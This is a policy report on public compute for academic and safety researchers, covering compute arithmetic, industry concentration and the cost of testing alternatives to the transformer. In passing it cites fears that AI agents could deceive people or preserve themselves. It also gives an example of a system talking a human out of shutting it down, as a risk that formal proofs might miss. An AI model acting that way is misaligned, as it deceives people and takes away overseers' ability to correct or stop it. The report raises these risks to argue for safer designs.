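# Public computing power for academic and safety researchers as a way to influence which AI designs prevail

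## Background: the proposal, the units and who has the computing power

"Compute" is the computing power used to train, run or experiment on AI models. Public compute is compute that a government pays for and lends to researchers who could not afford it themselves. Some people concerned with AI safety hope it can influence which AI designs companies build. The leading companies all use much the same design, and nobody has shown that it is the easiest one to make safe. University groups and independent safety researchers have ideas for other designs, but they rarely have enough compute to test them at a convincing scale. Supporters think that public compute could help them find a design with better alignability, meaning one that developers can more easily make pursue what they intend and more easily check. Companies could then adopt that design.

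The hope depends on five things, and all five have to hold:

1. Companies leave promising designs untested, or test them too little to know.
2. Governments supply enough compute, on open enough terms, for outsiders to run a serious test.
3. Researchers spend that compute on testing new designs, and not on the many other things they could do with it.
4. The tests show which designs are easier to align, which is a different matter from which ones score best.
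5. Companies adopt what the tests favour.

The chance that a chain like this holds falls quickly with each added link. For illustration, if each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. At 60% each, it would hold about one time in thirteen. The research could still be useful if a link near the end failed. For example, a careful demonstration that no rival is easier to align than the current design would leave companies using that design, but safety researchers would still be glad to know it.

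Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues come close to the proposal in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024). They want public compute to go to research that industry would neglect, including safety work and exploratory research that might lead to "new paradigms in AI". They treat these as separate kinds of research, whereas the proposal is to pursue new paradigms for the sake of safety. The existing national programmes, the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), have a rather different purpose. Besiroglu and colleagues describe them as partly a response to worries about competitiveness and talent.

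### The vocabulary

An architecture is the structure of a neural network, meaning which computations it performs and in what order. A recurrent network processes a long letter word by word and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Page forty therefore takes no more computation than page one, but a name from page one may have dropped out of the summary. A transformer keeps the whole letter available and, at every new word, weighs all the earlier words for relevance. It can recover the name exactly, but the computation for each new word grows with the length of the letter. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and almost all leading language models since then have used it. Designs that depart from the standard transformer are called alternative architectures. Examples include Mamba, a modern relative of the recurrent network, and diffusion language models, which produce a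 rough version of a whole passage and refine it in several steps.

Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. The model receives the opening of a text, such as "The capital of France is", and predicts what comes next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the right answer more likely, and repeats this across a vast amount of text. Later stages build on the pretrained model. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training program makes the behaviour that led to success more likely.

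A paradigm is an architecture together with the way it is trained. A transformer pretrained on text and then trained with reinforcement learning belongs to the dominant paradigm, but the same transformer trained only by playing games against itself would belong to another. A safer paradigm therefore need not involve a new architecture. The balance between training stages also keeps shifting. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing part of recent gains to techniques applied after the initial training, although more compute for the initial training also continues to help.

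De-risking means testing a design at growing scale until others can judge whether it deserves a large investment. A group with a new architecture might train versions with 100 million, one billion and then seven billion parameters, comparing each with a matched baseline, which is a standard model trained on the same data with the same compute. If the new design keeps its lead at every size, investing in a version a hundred times larger starts to look reasonable. If the lead shrinks at each step, the group has saved potential investors a lot of money. Companies routinely test designs this way. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained why in a podcast remark quoted in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer. Before a long pretraining run, he said, "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing."

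### The arithmetic

Two formulas are enough to compare a university's machines with a company's. One gives the size of a training run:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula gives the result in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process the token. To learn from it, the training program then works backwards through the same parameters, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula leaves out the extra computation for very long texts and all computation in reinforcement learning. For models that switch on only part of their network at a time, it should count only the active parameters.

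The other formula converts chips and hours into the same unit:

One GPU-hour ≈ 0.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

A GPU-hour, the unit for most research allocations, is one AI chip in use for one hour. In this report the chip is Nvidia's H100, which analysts still use as the standard for comparing fleets of newer chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but a training run achieves perhaps 40% of that rate because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

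An award of 10,000 GPU-hours provides about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. Training a model with 7 billion parameters takes 42 billion FLOP per token, so the award covers about 340 billion tokens. Leading models train on tens of trillions, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

The 40% assumed here is close to what Pythia-1B, an openly documented transformer with a billion parameters, achieved. Its makers trained it on about 300 billion tokens, or 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP by the formula, using 64 A100 chips (the H100's predecessor) for three days, which is 35% of what those chips could do in theory. Groups without good engineers get less. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed a range of models on the sort of hardware universities own and found that estimates assuming full use of the chips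 were six times too optimistic for untuned code. At a sixth of peak speed, the 10,000 GPU-hours would cover about 140 billion tokens instead of 340 billion. Tuning recovered much of the loss, with their best settings running 4.3 times as fast on average as the defaults. A programme that lends chips without engineers may therefore provide much less usable computing power than its GPU-hours suggest.

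### What universities have

Khandelwal and colleagues also surveyed academics about their access to computing power. In April 2024 they circulated a questionnaire for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions answered, most of them PhD students. They were asked what one person or project could get, not what a whole department owned. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, while some had four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for renting cloud machines, 41% had no way to run one job across several machines, and 10% had access to an H100. Pretraining experiments were run by 17%, on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

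Fifty volunteers are a weak sample, and people unhappy with their hardware may have been more likely to respond. The figures are also more than two years old. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on them in November 2026, which suggests that nothing much better has replaced them. Answers also varied widely around the typical figure. One respondent taught at an American liberal arts college that had only four desktop graphics cards, while another expected a pool of 10,000 H100s for the universities of Switzerland. Allen and Taufer describe a similar spread in research spending. In the latest year of a survey of computing departments that grant PhDs, spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile and barely changed at the 25th.

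Four GPUs are enough to train small models. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that, with tuned code, Pythia-1B takes 18 days on four A100s. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, which is close to the worked example above, would take 170 days, and few doctoral students can wait half a year for one data point. A 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, the only alternative language architecture in their benchmark, needed 133 days on the same hardware, compared with 71 for a Pythia of the same size. The timings cannot show how much of that gap comes from the design itself and how much from the years of work that engineers have put into software for transformers.

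Many groups respond by skipping controlled pretraining experiments, which Khandelwal and colleagues think harms the whole field. Their example is CLIP, an influential 2021 model that links images to text. Researchers at first credited its success to its training objective, and others built on the idea before controlled experiments showed that the objective had been given too much credit.

Besiroglu and colleagues measured the same gap by looking at who produced the models. From a set of 650 notable models, they selected those in the top quarter for compute among models of the same period. Academic labs produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, only one came from academic institutions alone. They attribute the decline partly to lack of money, but also note that few PhD students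 have learned to run a large cluster and that academics often prefer questions that need little compute. More computing power will not reverse whatever part of the decline comes from that preference.

Academics turned instead to models that companies release. By 2021, about 3% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, studied or experimented on BERT, a language model from Google. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a popular open model can become the standard for architectures before competing standards have had time to develop.

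The newest count is even more lopsided. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%) to industry, one to academia, five to collaborations between the two, and two to other sources. The exact counts are uncertain because Stanford HAI lists 59 American models in its web summary and 50 in the full chapter, though industry's share is above 90% in both. A more serious problem is how "notable" is defined. The list comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. Under the definition in Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a model can qualify if it has over a million monthly users or cost over a million dollars to develop. Universities can hardly meet either criterion. They do better on citations, another way to qualify, but citations take years to build up. The definition therefore explains part of the gap, though surely not most of it.

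### What companies have

Several leading developers have stopped publishing the size of their models and datasets, so outsiders have to estimate how much computation goes into training. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Estimates for 2026 are higher. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the year's largest models. These two figures are closer than one should expect from such rough estimates. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 3 even in the records it is confident about, and a factor of 30 in its speculative ones.

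The formulas turn all this into one scale:

| | H100 GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Four A100s for a week, typical for an academic in 2024 | about 200 | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| The worked example: 7 billion parameters, 340 billion tokens | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Grok 4 | about 350 million | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 700 million | 10²⁷ |

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, if a public machine takes two years to go from announcement to first users, frontier training compute will have grown 25-fold in the meantime.

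Testing a design doesn't require a full-size run, so comparing public computing power with companies' final training runs is harsh. The computing power companies use for experiments is a fairer comparison, but hardly a more encouraging one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 equivalent to 1.7 million H100s for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs. Half of OpenAI's fleet can supply 10,000 GPU-hours in about 40 seconds. The proposal assumes that few of OpenAI's experiments stray far from the transformer, which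 these figures don't measure.

A national pool of 10,000 H100s, like the Swiss one, is less than 0.1% of global AI capacity, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold about 71% of global AI compute, by Epoch AI's figures, and two of these companies, Google and Meta, also run frontier labs. A government that rents its public compute will therefore often rent from a company with a financial stake in the current design.

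## Why companies leave some AI designs untested

Frontier companies have plenty of chips for experiments. If they leave a promising design untested, it is because of the other drawbacks of trying something new and because of who would benefit if it worked.

### Chips and software that suit the transformer

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) names one of these reasons. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it beats its rivals because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is the better idea. Hooker's main example is the neural network. By 1989 researchers had most of the algorithms that deep networks need, but the processors of the time carried out instructions mostly one after another. Neural networks mostly multiply large grids of numbers, which is much faster in parallel. Deep networks succeeded only when researchers began using graphics chips (GPUs) made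 for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later researchers did the same with two cores and four GPUs.

Software can also hold back an idea. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers wrote in LISP or Prolog, languages suited to logical rules. Anyone who preferred neural networks had to build them in low-level code.

Designs that resemble existing neural networks now have the advantage. By Hooker's 2020 figures, a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so chipmakers optimise for models that already sell. She reports that capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips. The transformer's lead also extends well beyond language. As *The Giant Hippocampus*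 (2026) points out, developers now turn text, images and sound into tokens for a transformer, so the software that spreads a transformer over thousands of GPUs serves all these fields. A rival design has to compete with tools that all of them helped to pay for.

Nobody can say how many good ideas have been lost this way, as Hooker concedes, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. The disadvantage also varies a lot between designs. Any design that consists largely of matrix multiplications will run well on a GPU, whether or not it is a transformer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gave text diffusion as an example of a design that specialised hardware might leave neglected. But diffusion models now attract investors partly because they use the hardware well. According to the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, their proponents promise far shorter waiting times, since the model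 generates whole blocks of output in parallel.

The transformer may also have won partly on merit. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) started from a standard transformer and optimised its architecture separately for different tasks. This helped a great deal on artificial algorithmic tasks but much less on ordinary text and computer code. That suggests the standard transformer is already close to a local optimum for text and code, where small changes gain little. A very different design could still be better, but a company that tinkers with its transformer and sees no improvement has little reason to look for one.

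### The cost of switching and the risk of a large run

Testing an unfamiliar design takes more computing power than testing a familiar one, even at the same size. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform for comparing language-model architectures. If a new design is close to the standard model, its inventors can reuse the standard model's size and training settings, such as how far each training step moves the parameters. They then need only five training runs, one at each of five levels of compute. A design that differs a lot needs its own search for a good size and settings. That search covers four to six model sizes at each level and 16 combinations of settings for each size, for a total of 320 to 480 runs.

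Skipping the search for good training settings is risky because bad settings can make a good design look poor. Stopping training early can do the same. When Wang and colleagues trained one model with a range of settings, the version that ranked first before the final phase of training finished last, and the version that ranked eighth finished first.

There is less evidence about the cost of retraining staff, and most of it comes from economic theory and other technologies. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) compares AI with the QWERTY keyboard. As more people learned to type on QWERTY, manufacturers had more reason to keep producing it, which in turn gave more people a reason to learn it. Similarly, each engineer who knows how to debug a transformer makes the next transformer project a little cheaper. This can keep a design in use long after it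 has lost its original advantages.

Companies also avoid unproven designs because they risk wasting a large training run. Suppose a company can afford one such run this year. The standard design, the transformer, will produce a model worth 1 unit. An unproven design has a 20% chance of producing a model worth 3 and an 80% chance of producing one worth 0.2, so its expected value is 0.76 and the company stays with the transformer. But if a small test could reliably show which case holds, the company would use the new design only when it works, raising the expected value to 1.4, minus the cost of the test. In this invented example, fear of wasting a large run is a poor reason to skip small tests. It is a better reason when small tests are unreliable, as they can be for architectures whose advantage changes with scale.

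Companies may skip the small tests anyway, because their researchers have more urgent things to do. According to The Decoder, Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, says he left because such fundamental research was no longer a priority there. He was raising money for a competitor at the time, so he had an interest in describing OpenAI this way.

### Safety benefits that go to other people

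All the obstacles so far apply to any new design, including one that would make its owner rich. A design whose advantage is safety faces another. Suppose it costs a company an extra amount C and reduces the expected harm from the company's models by H. The company would bear only a fraction s of that harm itself, through lawsuits and lost customers, for example. Switching pays for the company only if

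s × H > C

while society as a whole gains whenever H > C. If the extra cost is $100 million and the company's share of the harm is 5%, the company will turn down every design that would prevent between $100 million and $2 billion of harm.

Klinger and colleagues draw on economic models with a similar result for technological variety in general. In one, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, researchers have strong incentives to keep improving the dominant technology even when society would benefit from continued work on an alternative. The forum post *Reshaping the AI Industry* describes a hypothetical reliable solution to alignment that adds 10% to the compute needed for training, and says the industry probably would not adopt it. For a model the size of GPT-6 Astra, 10% is about 70 million GPU-hours, or 7,000 times the award in the earlier worked example.

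Companies still bear a significant share of the harm their AI systems cause. Customers don't want an AI agent that deletes their files, so companies spend heavily on preventing such failures. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes alignment and testing before release as a focus of corporate AI research. But most of that work is meant to make a company's existing kind of model safer, not to find out whether another kind would have been easier to make safe.

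### Does company research cover fewer topics?

If these pressures matter, research by companies should be narrower than research by universities. Klinger and colleagues tested this using the AI papers among 1.84 million papers posted to the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020. They used a program to identify topics by grouping words that tend to appear together in the abstracts. They then measured diversity in three ways: how evenly the papers spread over the topics, how different the topics are from one another, and a combination of the two.

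The comparison used random samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, because a larger collection usually covers more topics. The samples of papers with company involvement were less diverse on all three measures. Companies did more than their share of work on recommendation systems, advertising and software for GPUs, and universities did more on health, law and ethics. Across AI research as a whole, diversity rose after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017.

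The results for individual organisations are much weaker. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how much each one published, and estimated the effect of being a company in 18 different ways. Only five of the estimates are more than twice their standard error, although all five suggest that companies do narrower research. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest institutions, along with Google and Microsoft, but the margins of error were wide. This matters for public compute because universities like these can make good use of a large award.

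Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, repeated the comparison with different data: about 9,250 papers that came with computer code, from four fields of AI. The measure was Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of topic i. If a group spreads its work evenly over four topics, its entropy is 1.39. If it puts 97% into one topic and 1% into each of the others, its entropy is 0.17. After adjusting for the number of papers, academic research was more diverse in all four fields. Papers with at least one company author also combined topics in more conventional ways, and teams that mixed company and university researchers looked like pure company teams. A public programme that requires an industrial partner may therefore lose some of the variety it is paying for.

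Neither study measured whether companies neglect architectures. A university paper about MRI scans adds to the diversity of topics without testing a new kind of network, and in Klinger and colleagues' data, companies did more than their share of work on recurrent networks, now one of the main alternatives to the transformer. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) comes somewhat closer to measuring originality, by scoring AI conference papers on how unusual their combinations of cited work are. By this measure, the median paper by a purely academic team in 2020 was 2.8 times as unusual as the median paper by a company team. Unusual citations are a rough sign of unusual ideas, and many unusual ideas are bad. Company teams produced 25 of the state-of-the-art models that Liang and colleagues counted for 2022, and academic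 teams produced two.

Universities may be losing this advantage. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that computer science papers are becoming more similar in topic as the field focuses on deep learning and generative AI, while mathematics and physics papers have stayed as varied. Academics who do work on new architectures are also cited relatively little. Wang and colleagues counted 2,919 papers on language-model architecture from late 2023 to October 2026. University and independent researchers working without outside partners wrote about a third of them but received less than 10% of the citations. The remaining papers include work by nonprofits and government bodies as well as companies, so the companies' own share is smaller than these figures suggest.

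### Companies and start-ups that do try alternatives

Companies do test designs other than the standard transformer. Wang and colleagues note that the teams behind DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, three Chinese families of models, routinely introduce architectural changes, and that hybrids of the transformer with other designs have become mainstream. But companies rarely publish the ideas they tried and dropped. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a design is untested or failed in private, and a public programme may use its compute to repeat experiments that several companies have already run.

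Investors have also become much keener on alternatives. Venture funding for model developers outside the frontier labs stayed below $1 billion a quarter until early 2024 and then climbed, according to Radical Ventures, which calls the current market a frenzy. The largest investment among the recent start-ups went to AMI Labs, founded by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Sacra's market-research profile *AMI Labs*. The company is building "world models", which learn from sensor data to predict what will happen in the physical world. Its investors include the chipmaker Nvidia.

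Flapping Airplanes has $180 million and wants to build models that learn from far less data than transformers need, according to TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI*. Tworek's company, Core Automation, was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion for models that need a hundredth of the data and keep learning from experience. Hooker's start-up, Adaption Labs, raised $50 million for systems that adapt cheaply to the task at hand, Fortune (2026) reports.

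These sums are large next to an academic grant. If Flapping Airplanes spent a third of its money on computing power, at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, it could buy 20 million GPU-hours, enough for 2,000 awards of 10,000 GPU-hours each. Some of its money comes from backers of the current design, including GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company. According to GV's *Better Wings*, firms that funded the established labs are funding this one too. Designs that promise cheaper or more capable AI therefore no longer have to wait for government support.

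But investors are choosing these designs for the money they might make. Sacra lists "safe control" among the aims of AMI Labs, though the main selling points elsewhere are speed, adaptability and learning from less data. Some of the new designs could well be harder to check than a transformer. If a model keeps learning after its release, its developer's earlier tests may no longer describe it. Another start-up, Pathway, is working on models that reason "in latent space" (Lorica, 2026, *What Comes After Transformers?*). Such a model does its intermediate thinking in numbers instead of words, so a safety team can't simply read it.

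### Designs whose main advantage is safety

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a different direction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The leading companies are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions in the world. Bengio and his colleagues fear that such systems will deceive people or try to preserve themselves, so they want to develop a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. It would form theories to explain what it observes, and answer questions with probabilities. Researchers could use it to speed up science, and also to estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

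An obvious objection is that anyone can turn a good enough predictor into something like an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answers. The proposal would remove the danger of a system acting on goals that nobody gave it, but much of the danger from its users would remain. It also leaves out what companies most want to sell, although they might buy the guardrail. Its network could be an ordinary transformer, so a search limited to new architectures would miss it.

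Formally verified systems are a more radical option. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of an essay against building superintelligence, says that developers should be able to quantify the chance of failure and justify the figure, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. The strongest justification would be a mathematical proof. Developers would design a program to have a certain property, such as that a human can always shut it down, and then prove that it does. When the essay was written, this worked only for short programs and simple properties, but the essay predicted that AI would extend the method to much larger programs, such as the software surrounding a model, and perhaps to models themselves.

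AI has since become very good at proving theorems, so deciding what to prove is now probably the harder part. For example, "a human can shut it down" has to become a precise statement about code, machines and people. If that statement doesn't account for the system talking the human out of pressing the button, the system will still be dangerous even though the proof is correct. The essay calls for a large government initiative on verification. Computing power would help, but people who can write good specifications would probably help more.

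### Which kind of neglect public compute could remedy

Public compute can only partly help designs that companies neglect because they look inefficient. Public machines mostly use the same kinds of chips as companies do, so a design that runs badly on GPUs will run badly there too. But an award can provide the extra computing time such a design needs. If it runs at a third of the usual speed, a fair test takes three times the GPU-hours, and a programme can grant those hours to a doctoral student who has only four GPUs and couldn't otherwise get them. This is most useful for ideas that are too early or too odd for investors. For other ideas, start-ups already have more money, and the main public benefit would be that academics publish their failures.

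The case for publicly funded testing is stronger for designs whose main advantage is safety. Investors have little reason to pay for a test if a good result would mostly benefit other people, so the test may never happen without public or charitable money. But even if a company believes the results, it can decline to adopt a safer design that costs it more than it gets back. Tests run on public compute could change that decision in some cases by showing that the extra cost is smaller than the company had assumed. Where the cost is large, governments would need some other way to make companies pay it, such as regulation or liability.

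## How much compute it takes to test a new architecture

One training run of a new architecture can take seven GPU-hours or 700,000, depending on what the test has to show. The table lists the usual stages of testing.

| Compute for one run | H100 GPU-hours | What the run can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹–10²⁰ FLOP | 7–70 | Whether the design learns, and roughly how it compares with a matched baseline | Whether the comparison comes out the same at larger scale |
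| 10²¹ FLOP | 700 | Whether an early lead survives longer training | Most of the abilities that users care about |
| 10²²–10²³ FLOP | 7,000–70,000 | How well a model with a few billion parameters answers questions, writes code and handles long texts | Whether training stays stable on a very large cluster |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 700,000 | Whether the design trains reliably on a thousand chips and keeps its lead | The remaining factor of 1,000 to a model like GPT-6 Astra |

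The GPU-hours assume the same 40% of peak speed as before.

### Small comparisons

Researchers usually compare architectures by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) uses loss to compare the transformer with Mamba and with hybrids of the two. The models have between 100 million and 3 billion parameters, and each run uses 2 × 10¹⁹ to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 14 to 280 GPU-hours.

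A comparison needs several such runs. In the protocol of Wang and colleagues, a design close to the baseline needs five runs, ranging from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. Together they take about 100 GPU-hours, which an academic with four A100s could finish in half a week. The full search for an unfamiliar design takes 64 to 96 times as much compute, or 6,400 to 9,600 GPU-hours, and the same academic would need seven to eleven months.

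Two architectures can have the same average loss but differ in what they do well. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) therefore measures performance on short and long texts separately when it compares a transformer with six hybrids, at sizes up to 477 million parameters.

Small models can also reveal a specific weakness in an architecture. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on short pieces of program-like text. One task was to follow a series of changes to some variables and give a final value, and another was to look up one entry in a long list. The transformer was almost perfect at looking things up, but its accuracy on the first task fell quickly as the number of changes grew. A purely recurrent network had the opposite problem, and a hybrid could do both tasks. Mathematical theory had predicted this pattern, which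 makes it more convincing than a small difference in loss. But nobody knows how much ordinary text depends on either skill.

### Runs with a billion parameters or more

After the small runs, Wang and colleagues' protocol calls for training a billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens. One such run takes about 1,000 GPU-hours if the researchers already know good settings. Finding those settings for one of the baselines took about 11,000 GPU-hours.

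Benchmark scores can be misleading at this size. After the first 150 billion tokens, that baseline scored 25.7% on the science questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%, and comparing two designs on this exam at that stage would have measured mostly luck. A second stage of training, on another 10 billion tokens of long texts, raised the score to 42.3%.

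Merrill and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, went much further, training a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on 5.5 trillion tokens. That takes about 160,000 GPU-hours by the formulas given earlier. The institute had already trained a transformer of almost the same size, Olmo 3, so they didn't have to train a new baseline. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's final MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens. After pretraining it was still behind on computer code and general questions, but after the next stage of training it was ahead in every main category. The researchers would have missed this change if they had stopped after pretraining.

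Training the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 took about 10²⁴ FLOP. That would take a month on a cluster of 1,000 H100s and ten years on eight. At this scale, testing an architecture is also partly a test of engineering, and a failed run wastes a lot of compute. One recurrent-depth model, for example, had failed runs on a national supercomputer before one worked.

A thorough comparison of two designs takes more compute than its largest run alone. For *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) carried out 292 training runs with transformers and 380 with the xLSTM, a modern recurrent network, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The whole study took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 220,000 GPU-hours, and the largest run took about 59,000 of those hours. The xLSTM had the lower loss across almost the whole range of compute, which spanned nearly five orders of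 magnitude. But members of the same group had designed the xLSTM, and they compared only loss and speed, not performance on tasks.

### What past innovations cost when they were new

Many ideas that are now standard were first tested with far less compute than this. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models from Meta and DeepSeek. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used for all the models in the paper that introduced it. The total for the original transformer was 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including the runs in which its inventors varied one part of the design at a time. A single H100 could repeat all of these runs in 28 hours.

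Half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 language model GPT-2 (on the order of 10²¹ FLOP), and about half would have been possible on eight H100s. Barnett asked whether legal caps on computing power would stop progress in algorithms, and concluded that caps alone probably wouldn't slow it dramatically. The same figures suggest that academics with limited compute could still develop many such innovations.

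The results are less encouraging for architectures. Eight of the innovations are architectural changes, and only one of those, RMSNorm, came from academia. RMSNorm is a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a network in a workable range, and it took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 2019. Two changes that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 took 1.2 × 10²³ and 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 83,000 and 108,000 GPU-hours.

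GPU-hours also understate the difficulty of some experiments. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, usually because they speed up a calculation without changing its result. Some still needed many chips at once. For one method of splitting a model across a cluster, the researchers used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. A programme that lends eight chips for a year couldn't have supported that work.

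For innovations that needed significant training compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median cluster will have the power of about 1,000 H100s.

This growth doesn't prove that ideas are getting harder to test. Researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments, and Barnett points out that they could probably have managed with less. In other ways, the catalogue understates how much compute innovation takes. It leaves out failed experiments, includes only ideas used in successful models, and mostly omits later work by others to check that an idea still helps at larger scale. For a public programme meant to persuade companies, that later work may take most of the compute.

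### When an advantage grows with scale

Small early experiments are enough only if they show how good an idea is. Researchers measure this with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 300 GPU-hours to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 100, the gain is 3.

Researchers have often treated the gain as a single number that holds at every scale. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. In the paper's preferred statistical model, a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute for small and large language models. Versions in which progress could depend on scale fitted the data about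 as well.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, made the gain a function of compute:

f(C) = C / C′

Here C is the compute used with the old method, and C′ is the compute the new method needs to reach the same loss. A gain below 1 means the new method is worse at that scale.

They measured this function for the change from the LSTM, an older recurrent network, to the transformer. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. They searched separately for each architecture's best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower level, which takes more compute.

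The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted explain why. Both have the form

loss − floor = A × C^(−a)

where the floor is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent a is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives a gain that grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

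The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, so even very small runs can detect a large difference in exponents. Projecting that difference to large models is much riskier. The largest transformer in the study took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the formula for training compute. Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 budgets. At that scale, they estimate that all the innovations they examined together give a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. That estimate falls to 485 if the difference between the exponents is 25% smaller and rises to 35,860 if it is 25% larger. They also found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

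Gundlach and colleagues' result is about the old LSTM, and other recurrent networks may do much better. Beck and colleagues' xLSTM outperformed a transformer at far larger scales than those in that study.

The benefit of many smaller changes seems to depend little on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four improvements made to transformers since 2017, the scaling exponent hardly changed. Together, the four gave a gain of only 1.33×, although separate tests of each had suggested 3.55×. A small test can therefore show whether such a change helps, but the size of the benefit depends on the rest of the model.

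Mixture-of-experts models, which switch on only part of their network for each token, may be another case where the gain depends on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain over ordinary transformers at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates are far apart, but in both studies the gain rises with compute.

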